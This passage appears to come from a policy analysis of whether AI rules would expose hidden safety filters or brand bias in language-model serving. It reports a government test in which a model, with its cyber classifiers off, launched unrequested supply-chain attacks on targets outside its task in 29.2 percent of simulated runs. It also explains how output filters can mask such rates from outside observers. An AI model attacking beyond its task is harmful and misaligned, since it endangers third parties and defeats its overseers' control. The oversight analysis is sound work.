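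New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit that only checks whether a company follows its published safety framework might cover a filter named in the framework but miss a hidden preference for a brand.

The federal government can also request information as a customer. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 what information to seek when they buy language models. This can include system prompts, content moderation, and changes or controls that a reseller has added around another company's model. Of these US rules, the memorandum comes closest to describing the decoding layer, but it helps only federal agencies. The office also advised agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model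 weights.

The table compares how likely each rule is to reveal two kinds of undisclosed intervention to the relevant authority or agency. These likelihoods are inferences from the rules' purposes, since none of the rules mentions logit processors.

| Rule | Hidden safety filter | Hidden bias towards a brand |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation, Article 53 | Likely if the company relies on it to reduce systemic risk | Unlikely |
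| EU information request, Article 91 | Yes, if the Commission asks and the company answers fully | Only if the Commission asks a relevant question |
| EU evaluation, Article 92 | Likely with access to serving code | Possible, but the Commission needs grounds to investigate |
| California SB 53 | Possibly through the framework or a whistleblower | Unlikely |
| New York RAISE Act | Possibly through the safety documents or an incident report | Unlikely |
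| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Unlikely if the audit covers only safety |
| US procurement guidance | Likely if the agency asks about moderation | Possible if the agency asks about all added controls |

### Testing a model with its filters off

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The institute is a government body but not a regulator, so it depends on companies' agreement for such tests.

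The tests took place entirely in simulation. In 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked it to attack, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, carried out such attacks in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

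An ordinary customer couldn't have measured this. If the classifiers had stopped 90 percent of the attacks and returned what looked like ordinary refusals, the customer would have seen an attack in about 2.9 percent of runs. A model that attacked in 2.9 percent of runs with no classifiers could have produced the same figure, so the customer couldn't have known whether the model was fairly safe or the classifiers were blocking most of its attacks.

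Results with the filters off describe the model, not the product that OpenAI sells. To measure the classifiers' effect, the institute would need to repeat the same runs with them on. It also can't tell from the reported attack rate whether OpenAI switched off every relevant control. To check, it would need to inspect the serving system or compare the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model.

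### Evaluators inside the companies

Regular access could come from evaluators who work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

These promises are voluntary, and their scope is still unclear. To check decoding, the evaluators would need to see the serving code, the configuration files and the records of changes to both. They would also need permission to publish their findings, or at least report them to a regulator. Amodei proposed the evaluators as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so they may focus on new models and never examine how the companies sample and filter answers for customers.
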